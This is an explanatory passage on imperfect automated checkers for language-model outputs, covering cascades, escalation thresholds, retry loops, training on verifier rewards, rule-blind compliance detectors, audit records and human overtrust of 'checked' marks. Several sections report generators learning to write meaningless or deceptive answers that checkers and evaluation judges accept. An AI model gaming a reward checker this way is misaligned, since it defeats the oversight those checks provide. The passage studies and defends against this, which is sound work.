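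How the model scored proofs made a large difference. In the simplest version, it judged each whole proof 16 times, and the score was the number of votes to reject. At least two valid proofs got all 16 votes, so no proof could score above the threshold, and the system caught none of the 58 wrong proofs in the test. In the other version, the model first named specific errors and then voted 16 times on whether each was real. This version caught 45 of the 58 wrong proofs and rejected 2 of 50 valid ones.

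### A rule first, then a small model

In a *cascade*, one checker judges every output and another re-examines some of them. When a rule compares answers with an answer key, a small model can re-examine only the answers the rule rejects. This saves time and prevents the small model from rejecting correct answers that the rule accepted.

In the earlier example, the rule rejected 448 of 1,000 answers, and 48 of those were right. Suppose the small model accepts 60% of these right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. It then accepts about 29 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so about two in five of the answers it adds are wrong. The team should therefore measure the model on the rule's rejections, where wrong answers are much more common than in the generator's full output.

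Huang and colleagues tried this kind of cascade while training a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The second checker was a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and no special training in checking. The cascade raised the trained model's average on six mathematics tests from 55.0% with the rule alone to 57.3%, but training took 25.7% longer. On a set of general science questions, where the rule rejected more than half of the right answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

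TinyV, a checker of the same size that Xu and colleagues trained for this job, added less time. Gupta and Joshi report that it made each training step 6% longer and improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points. They also note that nobody reported how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

### Escalating to a stronger checker

A system can also use a small checker's score to decide when to call a stronger checker. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) uses two thresholds. The system accepts outputs that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the strong checker. This avoids the most strong checks when scores cluster near 0 and 1. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, the small checker's scores were less decisive, so avoiding strong checks reduced accuracy more.

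*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) presents a version called OMVV that adjusts the thresholds as outputs arrive. The user sets a target for each kind of error, for instance that the system should accept at most 20% of wrong answers. With that target, when the strong checker finds a wrong answer, OMVV raises the upper threshold by 0.8 of a step if the system had accepted the answer and lowers it by 0.2 of a step if it had not. These adjustments balance when the system accepts one in five wrong answers. A mirror-image rule moves the lower threshold.

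OMVV sends the strong checker a small random sample of accepted and rejected answers along with the doubtful ones. If the strong checker checked only doubtful answers, it would never find wrong answers that the system had confidently accepted. OMVV gives the sampled answers more weight to make up for the ones it didn't sample. For example, if it audits one accepted answer in ten, each audit counts ten times.

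Hajihashemi and Shen gave OMVV two small checkers, which cost 10% and 20% as much as a strong check, and let it learn which one to use. As problems got harder, it turned to the larger one more often. These are the results on 400 MATH problems with both error targets at 20%:

| | Smaller checker alone | Larger checker alone | OMVV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 76.6% | 58.5% | 16.5% |
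| Right answers rejected | 8.5% | 8.1% | 19.2% |
| Answers sent to the strong checker | 27.1% | 14.3% | 19.5% |
| Average cost (a strong check costs 1) | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

OMVV met both targets on all four sets of tasks and consulted the strong checker about 15% to 25% of the time. On MATH, the small checkers gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83, so OMVV also counted how many of the generator's other attempts agreed with each answer. This count probably contributed to the result, but it fails when the generator makes the same mistake every time. On two of the four sets, the strong checker was GPT-4o and its verdicts counted as the truth, so the figures leave out its mistakes. A 20% target is also loose, because if 100 of 1,000 replies are wrong, it allows 20 of them through.

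A small checker can be much faster if it first gives only a verdict, which is enough to decide whether to escalate. Gong and Chen studied a two-billion-parameter checker that writes a list of errors, which is empty if it finds none. Its output always begins with the same seven tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the next token shows whether the list is empty. Gong and Chen supplied the seven tokens as input and had the checker generate only the next one.

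This reduced processing time by 84.84% on 2,015 reports by coding assistants and left F1 almost unchanged (83.43 compared with 83.41). F1 combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct. The shortened output doesn't show where the error is, but a company could ask for the full list only when the checker raises an alarm. That happened for 43% of these reports and would happen less often with a more accurate assistant.

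### Retrying until an answer passes

Suppose a checker passes 20% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, and the system reruns the generator whenever an answer fails. If the generator is wrong 40% of the time, every 100 attempts include 8 wrong answers that pass and 54 right ones that pass. So 8 of every 62 delivered answers, or 13%, are wrong. On harder questions, where the generator is wrong 95% of the time, 19 wrong answers and 4.5 right ones pass, and 81% of the delivered answers are wrong.

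The number of attempts doesn't affect these percentages, because each attempt is a new draw from the same mixture of right and wrong answers. More attempts only make it likelier that something passes. Let a be the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and s the chance that it passes at all. Iyengar gives the probability of delivering a right answer within N attempts as

(a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

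As N grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1, so the probability approaches a/s, which is 87% for the easier questions above and 19% for the harder ones.

| Generator's error rate | Maximum attempts | Right answer delivered | Wrong answer delivered | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 54% | 8% | 38% |
| 40% | 5 | 86% | 13% | 1% |
| 95% | 1 | 4.5% | 19% | 76.5% |
| 95% | 5 | 14% | 60% | 26% |
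| 95% | 20 | 19% | 80% | 0.5% |

On the harder questions, allowing 20 attempts instead of one adds about 15 right answers and 61 wrong ones per 100 questions. Staff who see only that fewer questions go unanswered might mistake this for an improvement.

Questions vary in difficulty, so answers that pass only after several attempts are especially likely to be wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are easier and 100 are harder. Among answers that pass on the first attempt, 16% are wrong. Most of the easier questions pass early, so the share of wrong answers rises to 41% on the fifth attempt and 78% on the tenth. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, an answer is worth delivering only if its chance of being wrong is below 20%. In this example, the system should stop after two attempts and send the question to a person.

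Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real programs. They let models retry short coding problems until a program passed the usual tests, then ran a much larger set of tests to see which programs were right. The share of wrong programs rose with the number of attempts. When they scored a right program as 1 and a wrong one as −4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even though they treated attempts as free. With a high enough penalty for wrong programs, it was best not to use the model at all.

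Retrying also couldn't always bring a weak model up to the level of a strong one. If a strong model is right more often on its first attempt than the weak model's passing programs are, no number of retries will close the gap. This is consistent with the evidence that checkers catch a smaller share of a stronger model's mistakes. In Iyengar's analysis of programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, the usual tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. But GPT-4o wrote so many fewer wrong programs that a smaller share of its passing programs was wrong.

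### Picking the best of many

Instead of stopping at the first pass, a system can generate many answers and deliver the one with the highest score. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, compared this with retrying under an ever stricter threshold. They proved that, for a single question, both methods approach the same accuracy as the number of attempts grows. Let π be the generator's accuracy on the question, and let m be how many times likelier a right answer is than a wrong one to get a score at the very top of the range. The limit is

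mπ / (mπ + 1 − π)

If m is 10, the limit is 94% when the generator is right 60% of the time, but only 34% when it is right 5% of the time. A stricter threshold can therefore help when more attempts at the old threshold can't, provided that wrong answers rarely get top scores.

A checker's overall catch rate and a trial with only a few answers both give little information about m. Dorner and colleagues proved that two checkers can give the same results when the system generates few answers and very different results when it generates more. They saw this on school mathematics problems with a checker of 4 billion parameters and one of 32 billion. Results can get worse with more answers if the checker's highest scores are less reliable than those just below them. This may be why Cobbe and colleagues' small checker gave worse results beyond about 400 answers.

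The best way to select an answer also depends on the questions. Iyengar tested a score that combined many checkers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the answer with the highest score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers that language-model judges had accepted. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the combined score did worse, at 43% compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge. Taking a majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised success on GPQA by up to 4.8 points but made almost no difference on MATH-500. A third of the wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further calls mostly repeated the mistake.

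Some systems use a checker to choose each step while the generator is still writing, so later steps build on the checker's earlier mistakes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* warns that seemingly harmless errors can grow into complete failures this way.

### Training on the verdicts

Training the generator on the checker's verdicts means that the checker's mistakes can change the generator. In a common method, the generator writes several answers to each question and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

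Dorner and colleagues proved that this is closely related to retrying. Training usually includes a penalty that keeps the generator close to its original behaviour. As that penalty shrinks to zero, the generator's best strategy for a given question is to produce answers in the same proportions as a retry loop would. If 81% of the answers the loop delivers for a question are wrong, the trained generator would tend towards 81% wrong answers too. The actual share may differ, because real training covers many questions and what the generator learns from easier ones may help with the hard ones.

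Random errors mostly slow learning. With the checker from the retry example, right answers earn an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. The difference of 0.7 is Youden's J, which would be 1 for a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a theoretical analysis in which learning speed is proportional to J, so learning stops when J is zero and goes in the wrong direction when J is negative.

Experiments broadly agree with this analysis. In one that the analysis cites, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model's performance collapsed when only 30% were reversed. In another study, with a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

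Exploitable errors are more dangerous because each success makes the generator more likely to exploit them again. In a controlled experiment from the same survey, researchers made an otherwise accurate checker accept any answer that had a certain irrelevant feature. The generator learned to include the feature, and its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it was trained without the flaw. A second planted flaw limited accuracy to 64.3%. A third, which worked only half the time, did no such damage. The harm depended on how much extra reward the feature earned and how often the generator already produced it. A flaw can therefore ruin training even if it causes very few false accepts at the start.

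### Whether an imperfect checker is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) take the optimistic side of this debate in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and sometimes reversed the results of all the tests for a problem. At the error rates they tried up to 20%, the average final score was within one point of the score from training with correct results. At 30%, it was about two points lower. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, and at 20% the true loss could be as large as 2.9 points.

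This is partly because the researchers reversed the results for all of the generator's answers to a problem together. If this happens 20% of the time, training goes in the right direction 80% of the time and in exactly the opposite direction the other 20%, which leaves 60% of the original signal on average. The errors also fell on different problems each time, so the generator couldn't learn to trigger them. When the researchers instead reversed results for single answers or single tests, an error rate of only 10% lowered performance by 3 to 5 points.

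Their tests with real checkers were less encouraging. The best score was 0.900 with correct test results, 0.871 when a 30-billion-parameter model judged the programs, and only 0.704 when a four-billion-parameter model did. These were single runs, and the judges differed in more than their error rates, but the smaller judge was clearly not good enough.

Other researchers conclude instead that errors in the reward are destructive. Gupta and Joshi trace much of the disagreement to the type of error. One study that found harm used the generator's own wrong answers as answer keys, which taught it to repeat its mistakes. Scores fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. In Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, random errors mostly delayed learning, while errors that the generator could exploit led to a plateau or a collapse.

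The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Still, it suggests that a team can often tolerate random errors but should fix any exploitable error, however rare, before training starts.

### Why a more accurate checker can be worse for training

Huang and colleagues tried to improve their cascade by training its small model to check answers. The share of correct answers it accepted, among those the rule had rejected, rose from 49% to 62%, and more of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 rounds of training with the new checker, the generator's reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers got worse, because the generator had learned to write meaningless answers that the checker accepted. The generator's best average score was 55.6%, little better than with the rule alone and below the 57.3% it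 had reached with the untrained checker.

The accuracy test didn't reveal this weakness because it used ordinary answers. Those almost never include meaningless text, so accepting such text hardly affects a checker's score. But a model in training produces many unusual answers and comes to repeat whichever ones earn a reward. Huang and colleagues then tested checkers with 13 kinds of empty, meaningless or misleading answers. Their trained checker accepted 35% of one kind, up from 22% before its training.

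Checkers that output only a verdict resisted deceptive answers much better. The larger of two such models, xVerify, accepted no more than about 1% of deceptive answers of the main kinds. In a full training run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the generator kept improving. Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons. A checker that writes out its reasoning first can be misled by the answer it is reading, and the mistake carries over into its verdict. A checker trained only to separate right from wrong may also learn to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

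Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment compared only a few models, which differed in more than their output format. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which 5 of 10 training runs collapsed against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. A verdict-only checker is a sensible first choice for training, but it still needs testing with deceptive answers, even if a training run succeeds. The untrained checker in Huang and colleagues' cascade also accepted many deceptive answers in the direct test, and the generator may have been too weak to discover them.

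### Keeping the checker reliable

If a retest after a change of generator shows that the checker has become less reliable, a new threshold is sometimes enough to fix this. Iyengar compared 19 scoring models on answers from a weaker and a stronger Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of them passed more of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's. When he set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its right answers passed, the scoring models no longer tended to do this. Tests that only pass or fail a program have no threshold to adjust, so a team has to add new tests instead.

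Rules benefit from *fuzzing*, in which a program generates many odd inputs to look for bugs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, ran a loose and a strict version of each checker on the same faulty outputs. Any output that only the loose version accepts points to a missing check. For example, a checker for tool calls (structured instructions that a model sends to another program) accepted 437 of 500 faulty calls when it only looked for the required fields. Checking the tool's name reduced this to 374, and checking the field values reduced it to 187. Three more checks, for extra fields, repeated fields and stray text, reduced it to zero.

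Zero false accepts can also mean a checker isn't working. One standard validator in Ray's tests accepted none of 80 faulty calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A strict mathematics checker avoided all ten false accepts that a looser one made, but it could read only 76 of 100 test answers, while the looser one could read 90. A fuzzing test therefore also needs some right answers in unusual formats.

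Fixing the flaws that a test finds doesn't guarantee that no others remain. Gupta and Joshi describe how researchers retrained judges on deceptive answers they had discovered. The retraining prevented all eight collapses they had seen in earlier training runs, but a new search still found answers that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

The team therefore needs a second, trusted measure that plays no part in choosing or rewarding outputs, such as a weekly sample that people label or a stronger checker with better information. If the first checker's pass rate rises while the trusted measure stays flat or falls, the generator is probably getting better at passing the check rather than at the task. This can happen without formal training, for example if staff keep rewriting the generator's prompt until more replies pass.

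Using the trusted measure as a reward would expose it to the same pressure. It can also fail when it isn't used as a reward. In one study in the survey, a generator trained against a judge that reasoned before its verdict learned to write answers that also fooled the separate judge used for evaluation. People should read some of the outputs, including those with the highest scores. If they find a trick, the team should stop training, repair the checker, and return to a version of the generator from before the two measures diverged. Correcting the rewards alone may not remove the learned behavior. In the planted-flaw experiments, using a fully trusted checker on every second training step prevented a collapse, but the generator kept producing the feature it had learned.

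## What a check reveals to the people who rely on it

When the insurer's program flags "30 days", staff learn that the reply failed a check. If the program also displays the 28 days in the customer's record, they learn why the reply failed. They still don't learn why the generator wrote 30, because the program checks only the finished reply.

People can read a rule-based check and see exactly what its verdict depends on. A trained checker is harder to understand. It may name or even quote a clause as the reason for its verdict when the verdict actually depended on something else.

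### Readable rules beside a classifier

Pan and colleagues built their companions for classifiers, which choose among fixed labels such as "good credit" and "bad credit". The companion is an ordered list of rules. Each case goes to the first rule whose conditions it meets, and the user can take that rule's prediction or the black-box model's. The most accurate rules come first, so using more of the list gives readable predictions for more cases but costs more accuracy. This is the paper's credit example:

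| Rules used | Cases that a readable rule decides | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| The first | 40% | 0.2% |
| The first two | 70% | 0.3% |
| The whole list | 100% | 2.8% |

A transparency–accuracy curve plots accuracy against the share of cases that rules decide. The training method searches for a short list of rules with a large area under this curve, which is the average accuracy over all levels of transparency. If the black-box model is right 80% of the time and the losses are percentage points, the area is 0.4 × 79.9 + 0.3 × 79.75 + 0.3 × 78.45, or 79.4%.

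Readable rules can predict most cases with almost no loss of accuracy. In a list of rules that predicts juvenile delinquency from a survey, the first rule covers 84% of the children and is as accurate on them as the black-box model (93.3%). The last rule covers 2.6% and is right 52% of the time, compared with 71% for the model.

Readable rules also let people notice mistakes. As published, that first rule applies only to children who have been attacked with a weapon. This can hardly be true of 84% of the children, so an answer was probably coded the wrong way round. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) quote the maxim "understandable models have understandable flaws" and contrast such models with explanations produced after the fact, which can be misleading or unstable.

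Pan and colleagues also asked 154 people, mostly students of computer science or business, to choose between a rule and a black-box model after seeing the estimated accuracy of each. About 80% accepted a rule that was up to 4% less accurate in relative terms, for example 76.8% instead of 80%. About 60% accepted one that was 5% less accurate, and at least 30% still chose the rule when it was 25% less accurate. The respondents had nothing at stake, but their answers suggest that people differ too much for a developer to choose one trade-off for everyone.

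A rule can replace the black-box model on some cases because the output is just a label. No list of rules could write the insurer's reply about a burst pipe, and Pan and colleagues left text to future work. For free text, a rule can only check the output or supply single values, such as the deadline. A team can still use the curve to plot the share of claims that readable rules check against the share of errors caught, and see how many more errors it would miss by relying less on a trained checker.

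### Copying values that readers can trace

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a system in which a rule inserts data values into the text instead of checking them afterwards. The model receives a table of data and writes a placeholder wherever the text should include a value from it. In a description of a basketball game, for example, it might write `visitor.city` where the finished text should have "Portland". A simple program then replaces each placeholder with the value from the table, and readers can hover over the value to see which field it came from.

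With this method, the insurer's generator would write `claim_deadline` instead of a number, and the program would fill in 28. The generator could no longer write the wrong number from memory, but it could still choose the wrong field, such as the number of days for cancelling the policy, and the program would copy that value accurately. MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model’s responses* warns that a reader may not notice such an error. SymGen also needs structured data such as a table, and the words around a copied value can still be false.

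References are much more reliable if the model writes them along with the text. In the paper's test, three of the researchers judged the model's references in 20 game summaries, and over 99% pointed to the right field. Searching the finished text for values from the table gave the right field only 35% to 46% of the time, because many fields in a basketball table contain the same number.

In a study with 60 people, each participant checked four summaries against the table, two with traceable values and two without. Some summaries contained a planted error, in which a reference pointed to a field with a slightly different number. Traceable values made people 20% faster on average and 5% more confident, but no better at finding the errors.

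### Checkers that ignore the rule

SymGen's program uses the field it displays, but Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* that trained checkers often don't use the rule they are supposed to apply. In one of their examples, a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company keeps the data for 400. A *guard model*, a classifier trained to flag harmful or forbidden text, correctly flags the case. But it also flags the case when the researchers delete the rule or replace it with an unrelated one.

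Sadhu and colleagues measured this rule blindness on cases from 20 areas, including data protection, finance and the policies of online platforms. Their own detector was a probe that reads a language model's internal activations. They retrained it for each version of the input and measured how often it ranked a violation as more suspicious than a compliant case.

| What the probe received | Correct rankings |
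|---|---|
| The case and the right rule | 95.2% |
| The case and no rule | 95.5% |
| The case and a shuffled rule | 95.5% |
| The case and a rule from another area | 95.5% |
| The right rule and no case | 56.3% |

The paper reports the same failure in every guard model tested, but some of these failures are unsurprising. Llama Guard 3, for instance, has a fixed list of forbidden categories and never receives the rule, so it couldn't have used it.

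The result for Latent Policy Guard (LPG) is more worrying, because this model takes written policies as input. LPG flagged 182 of 200 violations when given the broken rule and four irrelevant ones with each. Removing the broken rule changed its verdict in 44.5% of those 182 cases. Replacing the rule with a version that allowed the conduct changed the verdict in only 7.1%, so LPG still flagged about 169 cases that were now compliant.

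Yet LPG correctly gave the broken rule's position in the list 91% to 95% of the time when the list included it. LPG could apparently find the rule on the right topic without applying its terms, but a reviewer who saw "violates rule 3" would naturally assume that the content of rule 3 had decided the verdict. If a company tightened its travel policy, such a checker might cite the new clause correctly but give verdicts that didn't depend on it.

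### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

A checker can score well without using the rule if the test cases give away the answer. To see how often this happens, Sadhu and colleagues trained a simple model that only counts words. It roughly matched or beat their probe on four of seven public compliance benchmarks, ranking cases correctly about 90% to 98% of the time. On one of the four, AIReg-Bench, the style of the documents revealed the labels, even though human experts had assigned them. On another, SafePyramid, the model could predict the labels from the words of the rule alone, without the conversation the checker was meant to judge.

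The test was therefore built so that neither the rule nor the case alone predicts the verdict. In one example, a bank may run simplified checks on dormant accounts with small balances. The first rule sets the limit at $1,000 for retail accounts and $5,000 for institutional ones, and the second swaps the limits. The account holds $2,500 under both rules.

| | Retail account | Institutional account |
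|---|---|---|
| First rule | Violation | Compliant |
| Second rule | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each case appears once with each verdict. To get all four right, a checker has to identify the type of account, find its limit in the rule and compare the limit with the balance. The full test has 200 such sets of four. A checker that guessed would get a whole set right one time in 16.

| Checker | Correct rankings | Sets with all four verdicts right |
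|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 50.0% | 0% |
| LPG | 53.5% | 1.0% |
| Best probe retrained on these cases | 67.0% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, immediate verdict | 50.7% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning step by step | 84.9% | 74.4% |

The last two rows come from the same model with different instructions. The model failed completely when it gave only a one-word verdict, but did fairly well when it wrote out its reasoning first. However, the researchers tried this with only one prompt on about 40 of the sets, and the 95% interval runs from 59% to 85%. Writing out the reasoning also took far more computation than giving a one-word verdict. The result shows that the test is solvable, but not that every checker has to reason in writing to solve it.

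This creates a conflict for anyone training a generator, because checkers that output only a verdict resisted deceptive answers better in Huang and colleagues' experiments. A team may need to test both kinds of checker on changed rules as well as on deceptive text.

### When the rule or the evidence disappears

A checker that gives the same verdict without the rule may still be right, because some cases are so clear that anyone could guess the verdict. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested five models on up to 200 cases from each of 20 areas. They deleted each rule, swapped it for one from another area, or reversed its obligations by changing "must" to "must not". Verdicts changed after 5.3% of deletions, 8.2% of swaps and 7.0% of reversals.

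The four general-purpose models were still right on 90% to 92% of the original cases. The fifth, Llama Guard 3 with a custom prompt, was right on 51% because it labeled almost everything compliant. Someone looking only at accuracy could see that Llama Guard 3 had failed, but couldn't tell whether the other four models were using the rules.

The researchers then picked out cases in which deleting the rule had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. Swapping the rule in these cases changed 73% to 100% of verdicts. The researchers take this as evidence that models follow the rule when the answer depends on it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they had selected only cases where deleting the rule changed the verdict. It does show that the rule affected the models' verdicts in some cases.

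How often a model changes its verdicts also depends on the material. One of the models changed 8% of its verdicts on the compliance cases but 32% on a set of questions about contracts, where it was right 79% of the time. A low rate on one collection is therefore a reason to look closer, because the same model may change its verdicts more often on another.

Asking the models to quote the most relevant clause before giving a verdict didn't fix the problem. No model became significantly more accurate, and one model's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points on the cases where verdicts had seemed to depend least on the rule.

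Fact-checking models can ignore evidence in a similar way. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models judge claims against numbered sentences and cite the ones they used. The researchers then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, up to four times. Suppose a model cites the sentence establishing that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. Once that sentence is deleted, the model should answer that it doesn't have enough information to judge the claim. Instead, models often kept the same verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence.

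The usual training made this worse. A Llama model trained on claims with their evidence judged 96.2% of claims correctly, but it kept 89% of that accuracy after the first deletion of evidence. It kept almost as much after the fourth, so evidence left in the document can't explain much of the remaining accuracy. The model was probably relying on what it had learned in training.

Deng and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of examples, one with the evidence and one without, and labeled the second "not enough information". The model's accuracy was 95.7% and fell almost to zero after the first deletion, as it should. The change also carried over to other collections of claims, although accuracy on one about climate change was 75%, compared with 84% after ordinary training. This method trains a checker to detect missing evidence, but it doesn't test whether the checker would switch its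 verdict if the evidence were reversed.

### Changing the rule to test a checker

A team can run its own version of these tests without labelling anything, because it writes the changes and so knows the right verdicts. Suppose a simplified handbook requires approval only for trips of more than five days. The team checks two opposite replies about whether an employee needs approval for a four-day trip, then changes the clause and checks both again.

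| Clause that the checker receives | "You don't need approval" | "You need approval" |
|---|---|---|
| Trips over five days need approval | Pass | Flag |
| Trips of six days or more need approval | Pass | Flag |
| Trips over three days need approval | Flag | Pass |
| No clause | Could not check | Could not check |
| A clause about meal allowances | Could not check | Could not check |

The first and third rows form a crossed set like the bank example, and the team should count how often the checker gets all four verdicts right. If trips last whole days, the second row changes only the wording, so the verdicts should stay the same. A checker that changes them is reacting to the clause's wording. In the last two rows, a checker with only two possible verdicts should flag both replies as unsupported.

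About 40 crossed sets, written from different clauses, are enough to expose a serious problem. If the checker gets 36 of 40 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 77% to 96%. Some of the changed limits should be unusual, because a checker can get familiar ones right from memory.

Rule-based checks need this test too. A program that reads the limit from the handbook will apply the new limit, but one with the number five typed into its code won't. If a small model fails, the simplest fix is to have a program check numerical limits instead. For rules that a program can't apply, the team can let the model reason before giving its verdict, or train it on pairs of examples that differ only in the rule, and then repeat the test with new clauses.

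### What to record

An audit record should let someone repeat a check months later and see exactly what the checker received, including the full text of the rule as it appeared in the prompt, which is easy to overlook. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, the standard prompt cut every rule off after 300 characters, so some verdicts may have ignored a clause because the model never received it. Nobody could have discovered this from a record containing only "GDPR, storage limitation". The table shows a possible record for one sentence of the insurer's reply.

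| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Sentence checked, and where it appeared | "Your policy covers burst pipes", first sentence of the draft |
| Generator and its version | Reply assistant, November 2026 |
| Reference, version and exact text supplied | Home policy, version 7, full text of clauses 2.1 to 2.4 |
| Text cut off or left out | None |
| Checker, version and settings | Small checking model 2.1, flags scores below 0.5 |
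| Score and verdict | 0.95, pass |
| Checker's explanation, if any | "Clause 2.1 covers escape of water" |
| Latest test with changed rules | 36 of 40 sets right, 12 November |
| What people did | Sent without review |

The explanation has its own row because it may not describe what determined the verdict. For the same reason, the record should list clauses 2.1 to 2.4 as text supplied to the checker, not as the grounds for its decision. A rule-based check can record the grounds for its verdict, for example that 30 and 28 differ.

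An explanation can also match its data and still be wrong. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (Pan, Meng and Suk, 2026) describes a small model trained to predict how much students would benefit from advanced mathematics courses and to explain each prediction. An audit found that 98.8% of the explanations agreed with the figures they described. But in simulations where the statistical model that produced the training figures was inaccurate, the small model repeated that model's errors just as fluently.

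### How people react to the marks

Some people take a confidence label to mean that the answer has already been checked. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "high confidence". One took such a label to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and so saw no need to check the answer. Others thought 85% confidence meant the chance that the answer was right, or the share of it that was accurate.

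The researchers then showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about plants, physics or medicine. Some people saw a high-confidence label and others a low-confidence one, whether or not the answer was right. On a scale of one to five, people's accuracy ratings averaged 3.77 for high-confidence answers and 3.62 for low-confidence ones. This difference is small, but it is as large as the difference between right answers, which averaged 3.78, and wrong ones, which averaged 3.63. One of the wrong answers recommended five times the usual starting dose of a blood pressure drug. After learning that an answer was wrong, people lost more trust in the chatbot if the answer had a high-confidence label.

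A written explanation can do more harm than a label. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people judged answers extracted from science articles, about 30% of which were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation of whether the article supported the answer. Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. People judged about as well with the paragraphs as with the full article, but the explanations made them less likely to notice errors. This may be partly because the prompt asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. For complex answers, the full article may still be the best choice.

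*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) studies something closer to a "checked" mark, an automatic checker that labels claims in data-driven articles as verified or misleading. The checker correctly labelled 12 of 29 misleading claims, and people using the system correctly labelled 15. Both labelled most of the remaining misleading claims as verified. Many participants trusted the checker more when it agreed with their own findings, but agreement is poor evidence when both tend to miss the same claims. Participants who were less comfortable with data were more willing to leave the decision to the checker, although they probably most needed a reliable one.

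Overtrust can cancel out the benefit of a good checker. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 replies are wrong and the checker flags 80 of those. Suppose that before the insurer had a checker, staff read every reply and caught 85 of the errors, so 15 reached customers. If staff now correct every flagged error but stop reading replies marked "checked", 20 errors reach customers. The checker reduces the number of errors that reach customers only if staff still catch more than 5 of the 20 it misses.

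A more specific mark may help. Staff who see "Verified" may assume that the program checked the whole reply, whereas "Excess matches your record: £250" shows them what it compared. The interface can show the relevant policy passage beside a sentence that a small model has passed, and leave unchecked sentences unmarked. During training exercises, the insurer can then mix a few replies with known errors in with the passed ones to see whether staff still find them.
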